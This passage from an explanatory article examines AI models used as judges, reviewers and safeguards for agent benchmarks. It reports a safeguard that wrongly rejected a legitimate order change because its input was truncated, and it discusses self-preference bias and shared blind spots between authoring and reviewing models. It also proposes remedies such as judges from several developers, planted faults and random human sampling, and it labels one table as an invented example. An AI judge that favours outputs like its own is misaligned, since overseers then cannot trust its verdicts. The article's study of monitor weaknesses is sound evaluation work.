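| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Rule: was a change expected, and did one happen? | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| The benchmark's own grader | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

The policy made no real difference to the weaker model and made the stronger one reject most of the good work. The fifth row shows a short program that calls no model. It did at least as well as any judge in the experiment, which is a good reason to try a plain check before a model. Its perfect score on the forbidden changes is less impressive than it looks, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the benchmark expected none, which is what the program tests. The program also needs someone to record in advance whether each task should lead to a change, and it doesn't check whether an expected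 change was the right one.

The human labels have limits too. Im was one of the two labellers, and the other worked at the same organisation. They often disagreed about whether an agent had followed the policy, and on that question no evaluator did better than calling every conversation compliant.

One fault in the study came from the code that prepared a model's input, not from any model's judgement. Im had also tried a model as a safeguard that checked each change before the agent made it. In a shop conversation, the safeguard rejected a legitimate order change five times, mostly on the ground that nothing confirmed the order's status. The status was in the data, but the code kept only the first 800 characters of each message, and the status came at character 950. The code that feeds an AI reviewer needs review too, and a useful first test is whether the reviewer receives the whole file.

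### Do authors and reviewers share the same faults?

People object to AI review because the reviewer may share the author's blind spots. For example, a model that expects refusals to include "I'm sorry" might write a refusal grader that looks for that phrase, then find nothing wrong with the grader when it reviews the code. A model from another company could make the same mistake if it learned from similar text. A model used as a judge may also favour the tested model's answers if they resemble its own. Im lists self-preference among the biases that earlier research has documented in model judges.

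The same AI system often fills more than one role. Contributors to the Inspect Evals register may write code with Claude's help, Claude checks the submission, and people use the evaluation to test Claude. In the τ²-bench study, the main judge was the same model as one of the two agents, and it agreed least with the benchmark's grader on that agent's airline conversations (48.8%). A shared blind spot could explain this, but so could a lenient judge combined with an agent that makes more mistakes. All the judges and agents in the study came from OpenAI, so Im's results can't separate the two explanations.

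*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), a healthcare benchmark, gives a more direct comparison. A Claude model drafted the cases and scoring rules, which people then reviewed. A Claude model also judged the parts of the agents' work that no program could check, and the best agent ran on Claude. The researchers then had GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, judge three of the agents again. Based on the original scores, these appear to be the agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1.

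| Agent's model | Tasks passed, Claude as judge | Tasks passed, GLM as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.0% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 18.7% | 16.4% |

With GLM as the judge, the order stays the same, but Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 shrinks from seven points to less than one. Favouritism by the Claude judge could explain this. However, a healthcare worker who checked nine of the Claude agent's runs agreed with the Claude judge on 66 of 69 decisions, which suggests that GLM may have been too strict. GLM also marked down the agent built on its own developer's model, so it showed no sign of favouring related models. Three agents are too few to settle which explanation is right, but the results show that changing the judge can change a reader's conclusion.

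### Three remedies and the evidence for them

One remedy is to use judges from several developers. The best evidence for this here comes from BenchGuard, in which five models together found 20 of the 24 BIXBench faults and the best single model found 13. The models also had different strengths. Only GPT-5.4 reported that a model grader was biased towards one way of solving a task, and only Opus 4.6 precisely identified a case of contaminated test data in ScienceAgentBench. But Tu and colleagues didn't compare five different models with five runs of the same model, so part of the gain may come from having more attempts. The five models also produced 383 findings for 50 tasks. Keeping only the faults that at least three models identified exactly would leave less to read, but it would reduce the number of faults found from 20 to 11. All five models missed one BIXBench fault, an ambiguous definition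 of a ratio.

These figures show that different models miss different faults. They don't show that a model is worse at finding its own faults, because people wrote or revised most of the material. Testing that requires faults with a known author. A reviewer could collect real mistakes that two models made while writing graders, and then have each model review all of them. The results might look like this invented example:

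| Reviewer | Mistakes by model A found | Mistakes by model B found |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Model B | 14 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Here each model does worse on its own mistakes, as the objection predicts. If model A had found eight mistakes in each set, it would be a generally weak reviewer. A real test would need more than 20 mistakes per cell, because chance can produce gaps this large.

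Planting faults is quicker, and a team can do it before every review. It tests whether the AI reviewer checks for the right things, but it is weaker evidence about shared blind spots. A model asked to plant a fault will choose one it can recognise, so a person or a model other than the reviewer should plant the faults. The studies of Auto Benchmark Audit and BenchGuard tested those tools on faults that people or earlier audits had found, not planted ones.

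The remaining remedy is for a person to check a random sample. Wang and colleagues did this for the tasks their tool flagged, which shows how many of its alarms are false. Checking a sample of the tasks it cleared would show how many faults it misses.

Suppose an AI reviewer flags 130 tasks in a benchmark of 500 and clears the other 370. A person reads a sample of the flagged tasks and finds that 73% have real faults, which suggests about 95 in all. The person then reads 60 of the cleared tasks and finds six faulty ones, or 10%, which suggests another 37 among the 370. The estimated total is 132, almost the same as the 130 flagged, but deleting the flagged tasks would remove about 35 sound ones and leave about 37 faulty ones in the benchmark. The estimate for the cleared tasks is rough, since finding six in 60 is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 20%, or roughly 15 to 75 faulty tasks.

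The sample of tasks that a person checks has to be random. Someone who reads only the tasks the agent marked as uncertain will never see its confident mistakes, which are the ones a second model from the same family is most likely to repeat.
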